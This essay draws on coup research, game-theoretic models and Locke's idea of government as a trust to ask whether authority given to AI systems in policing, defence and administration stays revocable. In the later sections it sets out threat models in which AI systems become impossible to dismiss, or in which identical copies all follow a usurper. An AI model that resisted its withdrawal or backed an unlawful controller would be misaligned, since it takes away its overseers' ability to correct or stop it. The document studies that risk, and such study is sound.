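# Civilian control of the armed forces as a model for keeping AI authority revocable

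## The problem of dismissing an agent that holds the weapons

Civilian control of the armed forces is the subordination of a state's military to political leaders who do not belong to it. In most stable democracies, generals step down when a president or minister dismisses them. Political scientists who study civil-military relations examine how governments secure this control and why some fail to. A similar question arises for AI systems that take over parts of policing, administration and defence, namely whether those who gave them authority can take it back.

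An employer who dismisses a worker rarely has to think about force, because the police can remove a worker who won't leave and enforce a court's ruling if the worker disputes the dismissal. A government that dismisses the commander of its army has no stronger body to call. The police are usually weaker than the army, and a court can't enforce its own judgment. The dismissal works only if enough of the people with weapons side with the government against one of their own commanders.

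Economists and political scientists call the person or body that delegates a task, and has the right to take it back, the principal. The agent is the person, organisation or AI system that receives the task. Delegation often runs in a chain. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes how the public in a republic delegates governing to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Generals therefore answer to politicians who are themselves agents of the public. In a 2021 article that the National Defense University gives senior officers to read, the political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn call the electorate the ultimate principal.

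A coup is an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. This definition closely follows the wording of Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who keep a worldwide register of coups. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The plotters need not be soldiers. Powell and Thyne cite the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which failed because he could not win over the army. According to VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023), they exclude the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 because a foreign army, Tanzania's, overthrew him.

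Their definition also leaves out the self-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally tries to keep power or to set aside the bodies that limit it. In a notice on its website, the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which keeps a second register, classes the January 2021 assault on the US Capitol as an attempted self-coup (it uses the term "auto-coup"). Feaver and Kohn deny that the assault was the kind of coup that worried the framers of the Constitution, since no commander used military units to seize power. The two judgments are compatible because the Cline Center's concerns a president, while Feaver and Kohn's concerns the army.

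Rulers who fear their own forces try to make a coup harder, using measures that scholars call coup-proofing. Generous pay is a common one. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, written by a group of master's students, describes a flaw in this measure: in a downturn, the money runs out just when officers' grievances are greatest.

A state wants a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it but obedient enough to do only what they authorise. Feaver (1996) called the difficulty of getting both the civil-military "problematique". The discipline and equipment that let an army defeat foreign enemies would also let it defeat its own government. A government can make itself safer from its army by keeping the army weak, but then it has poor protection against everyone else. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, still puts this problem at the centre of the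 field and adds that the force must be "properly sized" as well as obedient.

### The right to dismiss and the ability to do it

Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, had legal authority over the commander of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, but Tchiani overthrew him in 2023. Legal authority was not enough to make Tchiani's command revocable. Revocability is the principal's practical ability to end the agent's authority, and it requires four conditions to hold at once.

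The principal must be able to learn when dismissal is warranted. Politicians get much of their information about an army from the army itself, and Feaver and Kohn warn against military advisers who hide or omit options and information. Outside sources often provide little. Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, judges that very few democracies have fully developed the means of overseeing their forces. Even the US Congress, which has specialised committees, faces complaints that its staff are overworked or have too little expertise.

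The principal has to be the judge of whether a dismissal is warranted. Feaver and Kohn write that civilians "have a right to be wrong", because their authority comes from the voters and the law, not from superior wisdom. If a general could stay on by showing that the minister's reasons were bad, the minister could only ask the general to leave.

The second condition is a valid order, which requires that someone be entitled to give it and that the people who would carry it out know who that is. UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) describes two countries where this was in doubt. In Guinea-Bissau, the opposition held that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló's five-year term ran from his inauguration in February 2020, while the government counted from September of that year, when the highest court validated the election result. For some months of 2025, an officer could therefore have doubted in good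 faith that Embaló was still president. In Madagascar in October 2025, the president left the country, the National Assembly began impeachment, and the High Constitutional Court declared a power vacuum. The authorities that emerged from the military takeover have since used this confused sequence of events to defend the takeover's legality.

A valid order dismissing a commander takes effect only if others obey it. Guards must stop saluting the commander, and signals staff must stop passing on the commander's messages. Rank alone does not make them obey. In 2025 soldiers at Termit, a garrison in Niger, mutinied over poor living conditions and supply shortages. They detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate, as the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou recounts in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Part of an army can be enough to break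 the chain of command. UNDP reports that the Malagasy government fell within days after elements of a single unit, the army's personnel and administrative corps, sided with protesters in the capital.

The last condition is that the principal can manage without the agent. A government holding off an insurgency with one competent brigade could not safely dismiss the brigade's officers, even if they would accept dismissal, because the front would collapse before the government could train replacements. The condition therefore depends on replacement time, which is how long the principal needs to move the agent's work to someone or something else. Harry Truman could remove Douglas MacArthur in the middle of the Korean War partly because another general was ready to take command.

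The conditions for dismissal affect one another. An army that controls what ministers hear can make itself look indispensable. A junior officer who thinks the country cannot cope without the commander then has a respectable reason to hesitate over the dismissal order.

### Government as a trust

Whether subjects can take authority back also bears on whether a ruler has any right to it. The classic argument is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which describes legislative power as a trust that the people grant for a purpose and that is limited by that purpose (section 149). If the legislature clearly neglects or opposes that purpose, it forfeits the trust, and the power returns to the people, who may place it where they think best. In section 240, Locke argues that whoever appointed a trustee should judge whether the trustee has failed, since that person must have kept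 the power to discard him.

On this view, a government rules by permission that the people must be able to withdraw. If they cannot withdraw it, an observer cannot tell from their silence whether they approve or have given up. Those who think governments earn legitimacy by results will object that an irremovable ruler who delivers peace and justice lacks nothing important. Lockeans reply that somebody has to assess the results, and that a ruler whom nobody can remove in practice judges his own performance.

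Locke's account has two gaps that matter for armed agents. First, it gives the people a right to remove those in power but no procedure for doing so. Locke concedes in section 149 that the people can exercise their supreme power only once the government has dissolved. Elections, together with an army that accepts their outcome, provide a routine way to do what Locke could imagine only after a government's collapse. Second, Locke requires a breach of trust for removal, whereas voters and ministers in a democracy may dismiss people without proving one. Feaver and Kohn go further than Locke by giving civilians a right to be wrong.

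After recent coups in Africa, people who had welcomed the army as a way to remove a president had no way to remove the soldiers. In surveys across 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023, Afrobarometer found that about two-thirds of people rejected military rule, yet 54 per cent would have supported a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, read the answers as a request to the army to remove bad leaders and then return to barracks. That expectation had some precedent, since the median time before plotters handed over power was 22 days among coups from 2002 to 2020. After the coups of 2020 to 2025, however, the leaders in Chad and Gabon held elections that confirmed their own position, and none of the other takeovers had led back to civilian rule when Yekple and Mitkov wrote.

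### Why the comparison reaches AI systems

Most agents are easy to dismiss because a third party would enforce the decision. If a hospital cancels its scheduling software and the supplier objects, the hospital can go to court. Armies are the main historical exception, because the agent being dismissed is also the enforcer. A state that relied on AI systems to direct its police, operate its weapons and run the registers through which it pays and instructs its officials would create a second exception. The people who wanted to withdraw a system's authority might depend on that system to find out what had gone wrong, transmit the order, carry it out, and keep public services going the next day, so all four conditions of revocability could fail together.

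This problem is the strongest reason for taking lessons from civil-military relations, and it applies whether or not an AI system has ambitions of its own. A minister who cannot do without a system for a week cannot dismiss it immediately, even if it is obedient. The same is true if the official or company that operates the system refuses to give it up. Dismissal is also harder when the agent knows more than the people in charge of it. The *Primer* quotes Feaver's principle that civilians are "rightfully in charge" even when they know less than the soldiers, and an AI system could make that gap in knowledge much wider.

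The comparison has an obvious weakness. An army consists of thousands of people, any of whom may refuse a commander's order, and much of civilian control may depend on their ability to refuse.

### How often armed agents turn on their principals

Since 1950 there have been roughly 500 coup attempts by Powell and Thyne's definition, and about half succeeded. The Cline Center uses broader criteria and counts more.

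| Register and coverage | Attempts | Succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, world, 1950 to October 2023 (in VOA) | 492 | 245 | 50% |
| Powell and Thyne, Africa, 1950 to October 2023 (in VOA) | 220 | 109 | 50% |
| Powell and Thyne, Africa, 2020 to 2025 (from VOA and Yekple and Mitkov) | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| Cline Center, world, 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The figures for Africa since 2020 come from subtracting VOA's totals up to 2019 from the later totals in Yekple and Mitkov. Their figure of "112 coup attempts" only makes sense if it counts failed attempts alone. The eleven successful coups took place in nine countries, the same number that UNDP gives. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the country's ruler, Tchiani, for several hours in the capital, and the defence ministry said that it had regained control. Powell and Thyne have provisionally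 added this attempt, which brings the African count since 2020 to at least 18, and they warn of substantial revisions to come. Outside Africa, Myanmar had a successful coup in 2021.

Coup attempts are rare. The dissertation site *Coups and Regimes* records 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, which gives about a 4 per cent chance of an attempt in a given country in a given year, and about a 2 per cent chance of a successful one. The rates vary widely between countries. Eleven countries, led by Bolivia, account for nearly a third of all attempts. Haiti and Venezuela have each had 13 attempts, of which nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela. More than 90 per cent of coups took place outside democracies, according to LSE's students, so the 4 per cent figure overstates the risk in a settled democracy.

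The totals also depend on who is counting. The Cline Center's register lists 1,161 events, 281 of which are conspiracies that never became attempts. Its updates in January 2025 and February 2026 added 161 events. Of these, 113 came from reviewing other scholars' work, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had considered and rejected.

A success rate of one half does not necessarily give a general who tried tomorrow an even chance, because plotters choose when to act. Powell told VOA that as foreign governments grew less tolerant of coups, especially after 2000, coup leaders became more likely to wait until conditions at home were terrible or they expected to survive the response. Officers also give up plots they consider hopeless, and those plots leave little trace.

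A worse gap for studying dismissal is that nobody compiling these registers counts dismissals. The registers record nothing when a general accepts the order and goes home. They also record nothing when a president wants to dismiss a general but does not dare, although revocability has already failed in that country. In the students' statistical models, the military's existing influence in government predicted coups more than six times as strongly as the next variable, which suggests that a coup tends to come late, after civilians have lost much of their control.

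A record without coups is therefore hard to interpret. The United States has never had a serious coup attempt by its military, yet Feaver and Kohn observe that nearly every defence secretary since James Forrestal in the 1940s has come into office worried that the military had gained too much influence under the previous one. Brooks notes that open disobedience is rare in democratic militaries and argues that control lies in the daily work of oversight, which records of coups don't cover. A country without coups may have an obedient army, an army that gets its way without one, or a government that has learned to avoid giving orders the army would resist. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to know what officers expected to happen if they ignored an order dismissing them.

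## Why armed subordinates obey a dismissal order

A dismissed general stays in command as long as his subordinates keep obeying him, and each of them has to choose whether to obey without knowing what the others will do. A colonel may be arrested for abandoning the general too early or for standing by him too long.

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume asked how the few govern the many when the many are always stronger. He answered that all governments rest on opinion, from the most military despotism to the freest republic. A Roman emperor could drive unarmed subjects like cattle, he wrote, but had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

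Hume thought that neither fear nor reward could be the foundation of obedience. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by himself, so anyone who fears him is really afraid of the people who would carry out his orders. His power over those people rests on their own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". Reward raises the same difficulty, since a soldier who hopes for promotion from a general must already expect the general to remain in charge. Hume did not explain how presumed opinion forms, or how it can reverse within hours.

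### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied that problem in *Seizing Power* (2014) by examining what happens between the start of a coup and its end. He assembled a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and spent about 300 hours interviewing participants in Ghanaian coups. His definition of a coup attempt, quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), is narrower than Powell and Thyne's because it requires some part of the military, police or security forces to take part.

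According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, earlier scholars had mostly pictured a coup as either a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or a violent election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh argued instead that a coup is a coordination game, in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose.

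The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that his model is a standard puzzle in game theory called the battle of the sexes. A couple prefer different entertainments for the evening, but each would rather go along with the other's choice than go out alone. Similarly, officers in a divided army disagree about who should govern, but most would rather live under the wrong government than fight their colleagues.

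Some officers told Singh that they had backed the side that seemed to be winning although they would have preferred the other. His interviews with officers suggest that they do this because they fear the punishment that awaits the losing side and don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. They also fear starting a civil war. In Democracy Paradox's 2022 interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, he gave the example of Spain in 1936, where a coup that neither succeeded nor failed outright turned into three years of war.

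These are recollections, and an officer who joined the winners has a motive to say that he did it to prevent bloodshed. Singh tried to check the officers' accounts by interviewing other people who knew them. He still concluded that he could not establish the plotters' motives, partly because some who blamed a president's recent abuses had begun plotting years before those abuses.

### An illustration with invented numbers

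Suppose a minister dismisses a general, the general refuses to go, and a unit must choose which of them to back. The unit gains 10 if it backs the winner and loses 20 if it backs the loser. Its officers also care somewhat about legality, so siding with the government is worth an extra 3 to them, whoever wins.

| | Government wins | General wins |
|---|---|---|
| Unit obeys the government | 13 | −17 |
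| Unit follows the general | −20 | 10 |

Let p be the unit's estimate of the chance that the government wins. Obeying the government is then worth 13p − 17(1 − p), or 30p − 17, and following the general is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. The two are equal when p is 0.45, so the unit obeys the government if it puts the government's chance of winning at 45 per cent or more. Without the 3 points for legality, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

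A modest preference for legality thus changes the decision only of a unit that puts the government's chance of winning between 45 and 50 per cent. A unit that puts it at 30 per cent will still desert. For the unit to obey at any odds, its attachment to the law would have to be worth 30 points, as much as the difference between being on the winning side and being on the losing one. Some officers do feel that strongly, but a government cannot safely rely on all of them feeling that way.

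The estimate p depends on what the other units do, and they are making the same calculation, so a unit can't look it up. The same weapons, grievances and respect for law can therefore lead to opposite outcomes. If every unit starts out believing that the government has a 60 per cent chance of winning, they all obey and the government wins easily. If every unit starts out at 40 per cent, they all follow the general and the government falls.

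Legality has a second effect, which the 3 points don't capture. When officers can't consult one another, they look for a choice that everyone will recognise as obvious, and obeying a clear constitutional order can be that choice. An officer with no respect for the law may still obey a lawful dismissal because he assumes that his colleagues will. Singh describes the international norm against coups in a similar way, as binding people through what each expects of the others, even when their private convictions are weak.

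This helps to explain why dismissals in settled democracies are so uneventful. The minister doesn't need to change anyone's expectations, because officers already expect each other to report to the new commander. To resist, the dismissed general would have to persuade hundreds of officers, at roughly the same time, that their colleagues were about to defy a dismissal order, which none of them had ever done. It also suggests why coups cluster. In a country where the last coup succeeded, an officer has good reason to think that others will join the next one.

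### How a broadcast changes what soldiers expect

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French Algeria. They controlled elite paratroopers and the local radio station, and several commanders were waiting to see who would win. On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade every French citizen, and soldiers above all, to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on their transistor radios. Many of them refused to cooperate with the plotters, wavering commanders sided with the government, and the putsch was over by 26 April.

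The conscripts must already have known that de Gaulle opposed the coup against him, but from his broadcast they learned that everyone else in the barracks had just heard the same order. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that each person knows something, knows that the others know it, and knows that they know he knows it. A conscript who would have been afraid to disobey his colonel alone could now expect others to disobey with him.

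Spain's King Juan Carlos faced a similar problem on 23 February 1981. Civil guards under Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero were holding parliament at gunpoint, a general had put tanks on the streets of Valencia, and plotters were claiming the king supported them. In the early hours of 24 February, he spoke against the coup on television, wearing his uniform and medals. Singh, interviewed for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* in 2016, said the king defeated the coup with that broadcast.

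That probably overstates the broadcast's effect, since the king had already spent hours telephoning the regional commanders, and most of them had not moved. In the broadcast, the king also denied that the plotters acted in his name. This took away their claim to be the lawful side, so he changed the 3 in the illustration as well as the odds, p. The calls had a different effect from the broadcast, however, because a commander who put down the telephone knew what the king wanted from him but could only guess what his neighbours had heard.

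Plotters need common knowledge as much as governments do, so they try to seize the television station early. Singh told On the Media that he would advise them to say they have already won and to show their faces, because a general who appears in person is staking his life on the claim. The Turkish plotters of July 2016 instead had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. They also failed to silence CNN Türk in time, and President Erdoğan used it to address the country from a phone held up to the camera. Singh was unsure whether social media could replace broadcasting, since people who receive a message one at a time learn little about what others know.

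The plotters in Turkey did much of what Singh would have recommended and still lost, partly because crowds surrounded their tanks and every major opposition party denounced them. Orbach argues from this case that in a country with dozens of channels, neither side can silence the other, so each has to convince people it is winning even as its rival disputes it. This weakens Singh's emphasis on seizing the broadcasting station but leaves the coordination theory largely intact, because the crowds and the party statements were themselves public evidence that the coup lacked support.

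### Does strength or grievance explain the outcome better?

If fighting decided coups, the plotters with the most direct control of combat troops should succeed most often. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares coup attempts by two groups of officers between 1950 and 2017. It defines elite officers as soldiers who already belong to the political leadership, such as chiefs of staff, defence ministers and junta members. Combat officers are all the others, mostly from the middle and lower ranks. The numbers of attempts and successes below are calculated from the totals and success rates the paper reports.

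| Who led the attempt | Attempts | Succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

Singh sorted his own cases by rank into top, middle and bottom, and he too found that senior plotters succeed more often. He argues that a general can call a meeting, reassure other generals and control what the army hears, so that the coup looks settled before anyone has resisted it. Colonels and majors command the fighting units directly, but they have to convince people who outrank them.

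In *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) objects that rank may simply measure hard power, since generals can put more troops in the field. He adds that Singh's statistical case rests on only two correlations, with rank and with the outcome of earlier coups. The objection about rank has force, but a general's hard power consists of his soldiers' obedience, and he has it only if they keep following his orders when he breaks the law. The correlations can't show whether they follow him out of habit or because each has worked out what the others will do.

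Timing may also explain part of the gap in success rates between the ranks. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups as a coordination problem among elites in which the core group moves as soon as its chances justify the risk of hanging. The success rate then reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. If the model is right, generals may succeed more often partly because they have more to lose and wait for better odds.

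The failure of the Soviet coup of August 1991 is harder to explain by military strength. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was holding out in its parliament building. As Orbach retells Singh's account, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the junta were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the assault on the parliament, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

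Singh's Ghanaian cases give more mixed support. He examined in detail seven coup attempts between 1967 and 1981, two from the top of the army, two from the middle and three from the bottom. The most useful comparison is between two of the attempts from the bottom. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings tried to start a revolt in May 1979 and failed. On 4 June, soldiers freed him from custody, and the government of General Fred Akuffo fell. The army's equipment had not changed in the three weeks between the attempts, but Rawlings had stood trial in public, and the trial had made him popular with the ranks. The comparison therefore counts against material strength as the explanation, but it does not separate the effect of the soldiers' grievances from that of their expectations.

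In 1967, by contrast, junior plotters came close to overthrowing Ghana's military government by spreading confusion about who was in charge, until loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested them. In her review for The Strategy Bridge, Beth Rabinowitz argues that loyalty mattered more than messaging here, and she finds it odd that Singh counts the case in his favour. She is right that expectations alone don't explain why those officers acted. Somebody has to act before it is clear which side is safe to join, and people who do so have usually decided for reasons other than which side they expect to win.

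Theories based on grievance explain why coups begin better than how they end, but Singh was sceptical of them even on why coups begin. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he reported that plotters gave little thought to how the public would react, and that he found no link between coup attempts and either economic growth or regime type. By 2022 he had changed his view on regime type, telling Democracy Paradox that coups are most likely in countries that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. He also accepted that poorer countries have more coups.

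Orbach's strongest evidence predates Singh's data, which begin in 1950. On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. They told colleagues that the whole army had joined them, and some believed it for a few hours. Both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived, so the plot collapsed once people heard on the radio that he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, the senior generals were divided over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered them to crush it, after which no one with influence could support the rebels.

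Orbach concludes that ideology matters more than Singh allows. The German case can also be described in Hume's terms, since an officer who privately despised Hitler still had to consider what he presumed his soldiers thought. Beliefs about who deserves obedience determine whose broadcast will change anyone's mind. A Japanese finance minister who told the army to put down the revolt would have achieved nothing. Singh's theory explains why a signal from the right person works so fast, but not what makes that person the right one. A government can't create that standing at the moment it needs to dismiss a general.

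### When copies replace people

All of this assumes a force made up of many people who decide for themselves. Suppose a usurper gives orders to ten human-led units, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 89 per cent. If AI systems operate the units instead, and all ten run copies of one system that decide alike, they in effect make a single decision, and the chance of any refusal is only 20 per cent.

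How much this matters depends on how many refusals it takes to stop the usurper.

| Refusals needed | Ten independent units | Ten copies deciding alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 20% |
| 2 | 62% | 20% |
| 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |

Independent units are more likely than copies to stop a usurper when a few refusals are enough, but less likely when four or more units have to refuse. Human units rarely decide independently, however, and the coordination theory describes how they follow one another. This makes an early refusal more valuable, because others may see it and join in, as the conscripts did in Algeria. If copies have all accepted the usurper's orders, none of them will start this process. Real copies would receive different information and so differ somewhat, which makes the 20 per cent column an extreme case.

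If a fault gives each unit a 5 per cent chance of continuing to take orders from a lawfully dismissed general, ten independent units will almost never all stay with him. Ten identical copies of an AI system will all stay with him one time in twenty, because they all respond the same way, and the government will then have no loyal unit to send against him. Buying systems from several developers would help only to the extent that their models fail in different ways.

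*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served their people tolerably well partly because they need them, in large part as police, soldiers and intelligence officers. If a government does too much harm to the groups from which it recruits these people, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole organisations can also refuse particular orders. Automated security forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grew.

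The argument's main historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. The comparison is suggestive, but even those states still need human soldiers, so no country has yet tested the claim about security forces. The argument also gives a reason to value soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Soldiers who think for themselves are a risk to a minister trying to dismiss a general, because they may side with the general, but they may also be citizens' last protection against a ruler who won't leave. An automated force that never rallied to a dismissed general would make the minister's task easier, but it might also never desert the minister.

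A defender of automation can reply that every copy of the software could be made to follow the law. If all copies made the same decision and refused a usurper 95 per cent of the time, they would beat the 89 per cent that ten independent human units achieve in the most favourable row of the table. Software also has no career or family to protect, so the earlier illustration would no longer include the 10 gained for backing the winner or the 20 lost for backing the loser. Only the 3 for legality would remain, and the unit would obey a lawful dismissal whatever it thought of the government's chances. Engineers could also test the system in thousands of staged coups before deploying it, which is impossible with a human officer.

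This reply may well be right for the plain case of a general who defies a valid order, but it is weaker where the law itself is in dispute. In Guinea-Bissau's dispute over the end of the president's term, a force running one system would have adopted one side's answer everywhere at once. The usurper can also be the president rather than a general. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to parliament were deliberately slow to carry out their orders. Software that identified the lawful side by checking for the president's authorisation would have classed those orders as lawful.

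Whoever can change the rule that the copies follow can change how the whole force behaves. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI systems partly because such systems, if the state keeps control of them, don't build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction. A government that buys them for that reason has little motive to pay for a version that might refuse it. People would keep some leverage as long as they armed, repaired and updated the machines, but a usurper would have to win over only a few maintenance crews instead of an army.

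## How an agent's strength changes its reasons to accept dismissal

A general who is ordered to step down first decides whether to obey, and his subordinates then decide whom to follow. The stronger his force, the more attractive it is to stay. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) opens with Machiavelli's warning that a prince cannot trust a capable mercenary captain and will be ruined by an incapable one. Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma, or, in Feaver's term, the "problematique".

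### What a peaceful exit has to be worth

A short formula describes the general's choice, on the large simplification that he cares only about his own future. He accepts dismissal if

W ≥ qV − (1 − q)L

where W is the value to him of life after leaving, V is the value of holding power, q is his chance of success if he resists, and L is what he loses if he fails. The right-hand side is the average result of resisting.

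Suppose a general facing dismissal would gain V = 100 if he resisted successfully and lose L = 50 if he failed. With a 40 per cent chance of success, he expects 40 − 30 = 10 from resisting, so a peaceful exit must be worth at least 10 to him. With a 70 per cent chance, he expects 70 − 15 = 55, so the exit must be worth at least 55. If his chance is below one in three, he expects to lose by resisting and will leave without any reward.

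A government may prefer to threaten him with something worse, but threats work badly on the officers it has most reason to fear.

| Chance of success (q) | Exit must be worth, if L = 50 | Exit must be worth, if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −20 | −60 |
| 0.40 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.70 | 55 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 92.5 | 90 |

For a general with a 40 per cent chance of winning, doubling the punishment for a failed coup reduces the offer needed for him to leave peacefully by 30 points. For one who is almost sure to win, it reduces the offer by only 2.5 points, because he doesn't expect to be punished.

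The government can also change the other terms. Foreign states lower V when they refuse to recognise or fund a junta, and a rival armed force (counterbalancing) lowers q. A pension or an honorary post raises W. For an officer who has committed crimes, immunity from prosecution may matter more than either. If he expects prison after leaving, and W is therefore −30, he will resist whenever his chance of success exceeds about 13 per cent. Immunity that raises W to zero raises that threshold to 33 per cent. The immunity must cover only those who leave quietly, since an amnesty for failed plotters would lower L as well. Even then, it denies justice to the officer's victims, and other officers learn that they can avoid trial if they are strong enough to bargain.

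### Promises to an agent that has given up its weapons

A general who gives up his troops in return for a pension can do little to enforce payment afterward. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models this problem. In the model, a rich elite may create an army to repress the poorer majority. If repression fails and democracy arrives, the new government inherits an army it has no use for. It cannot disband the army for one period but will do so as soon as it can. The soldiers know this, so promises of good pay later are worthless, and the government has to buy their loyalty with a single payment now.

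To prevent a coup, that payment must be at least

β/(1 − β) × γ × (pay under military rule − civilian income in a democracy)

where γ is the coup's chance of success (the same quantity as q) and β measures how much soldiers value next year's income relative to this year's. Suppose, with invented figures, that β is 0.9 and that a soldier would get 100 a year under a junta and 40 as a civilian. If a coup has a 10 per cent chance of success, the government must pay him 54. At 20 per cent it must pay 108, which is impossible, because the 100 a junta would pay already takes all the revenue that taxes can raise. The limit is about 19 per cent. It is so low partly because soldiers whose coup fails merely become civilians in this model, so they have no punishment to fear.

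An oligarchy facing the same 20 per cent risk could keep the same soldiers loyal for 47 a year, because it needs them for repression and they can therefore trust it to keep paying. A democracy with a foreign enemy is in a similar position. If the enemy has only a one-in-ten chance of disappearing each year, the democracy can afford to prevent coups with up to a 35 per cent chance of success. In this model, an agent is harder to pay off when the principal wants to dismiss it for good than when the principal still needs it.

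Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that choose an army's size knowing that a strong army may later stage a coup. According to Amegashie's summary of their two-period model in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (2014), a government buys the army's loyalty if it can commit to paying a high enough wage in the second period, and keeps the army small if it can't. McMahon and Slantchev object that the model can't explain why real coups happen, because no coup ever happens in it.

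In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, the government breaks its promise to keep paying the army. One objection is that an army takes time to disband, and the danger of a coup in the meantime should give the government reason to keep paying. This objection is fair for an army as a whole, since soldiers can see mass redundancies coming, but weaker for a single general, who loses his command the day he leaves. His best protection is that the officers still in post are watching how the government treats him.

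Even a government that keeps its promises may not be able to make other countries or its own courts honor them. Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990 but stayed on as army commander until 1998, when he became a senator for life with immunity from prosecution. British police arrested him in London that October on a Spanish warrant, and in 2000 Chile's Supreme Court stripped him of his immunity. A dictator considering retirement at the time would have had to trust any similar offer less.

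### Why threats to the state affect loyalty

*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) considers dictators who need soldiers to put down mass opposition. The army uses that need to demand autonomy and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the ruler breaks the deal. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) describes three outcomes. A ruler who can do without the army keeps full control of it. Tunisia's presidents did this by keeping the army small and relying on the police, at the risk that a large uprising would overwhelm the police, as one did in 2010 and 2011. A ruler who faces an overwhelming threat gives the army whatever it wants. Between these extremes, both sides bluff. The army threatens a coup it would rather avoid, the ruler tests whether the threat is serious, and sometimes one of them goes too far.

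Intervention is therefore most likely when the mass threat is moderate, and Svolik's cross-national data on military intervention support this. Coups are less common when the threat is large, but civilians may still not control the army. In 1936 Cuba's president, Miguel Mariano Gómez, vetoed a bill expanding the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress complied because it expected a coup otherwise, so Batista removed his principal without having to launch one.

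McMahon and Slantchev reach a more hopeful result by considering what happens after a coup, when the general inherits the enemies of the ruler he removed. In their model, the ruler chooses a general and gives him resources, and the general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever commands the army afterwards must defeat an outside threat, foreign or domestic, or lose everything. Power is worth 1, the general's present position is worth b, and a coup lowers his payoff by c. The figures below use the values from their plots (b = 0.25 and c = 0.3) and an army four times as strong as the ruler's own guard, which gives a coup an 80 per cent chance of success.

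| Size of threat | Chance the army defeats it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 (large) | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general rebels when the threat is small but not when it is large. A large threat halves the value of everything he might win, but a coup still reduces his payoff by 0.3, so rebelling is no longer worthwhile. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can adjust the army's resources to prevent a coup, though this sometimes weakens the country's defence. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler wrongly believes the threat is large, he gives the general a strong army, and the general, knowing the threat is small, uses it to take power.

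In this model, however, the loyal general keeps his post. If he expects to be dismissed with nothing, loyalty is worth zero to him in both rows of the table, and a coup worth 0.10 becomes attractive even under the large threat. To keep him loyal, the ruler would have to offer a retirement worth at least 0.20, nearly as much as the post itself. An army that is loyal in wartime may therefore still resist its commander's dismissal.

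Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers can also be disloyal by staying in barracks while a crowd or a rebel army removes the ruler. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to fight for the old one. In Paine's model, only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite makes a competent army loyal.

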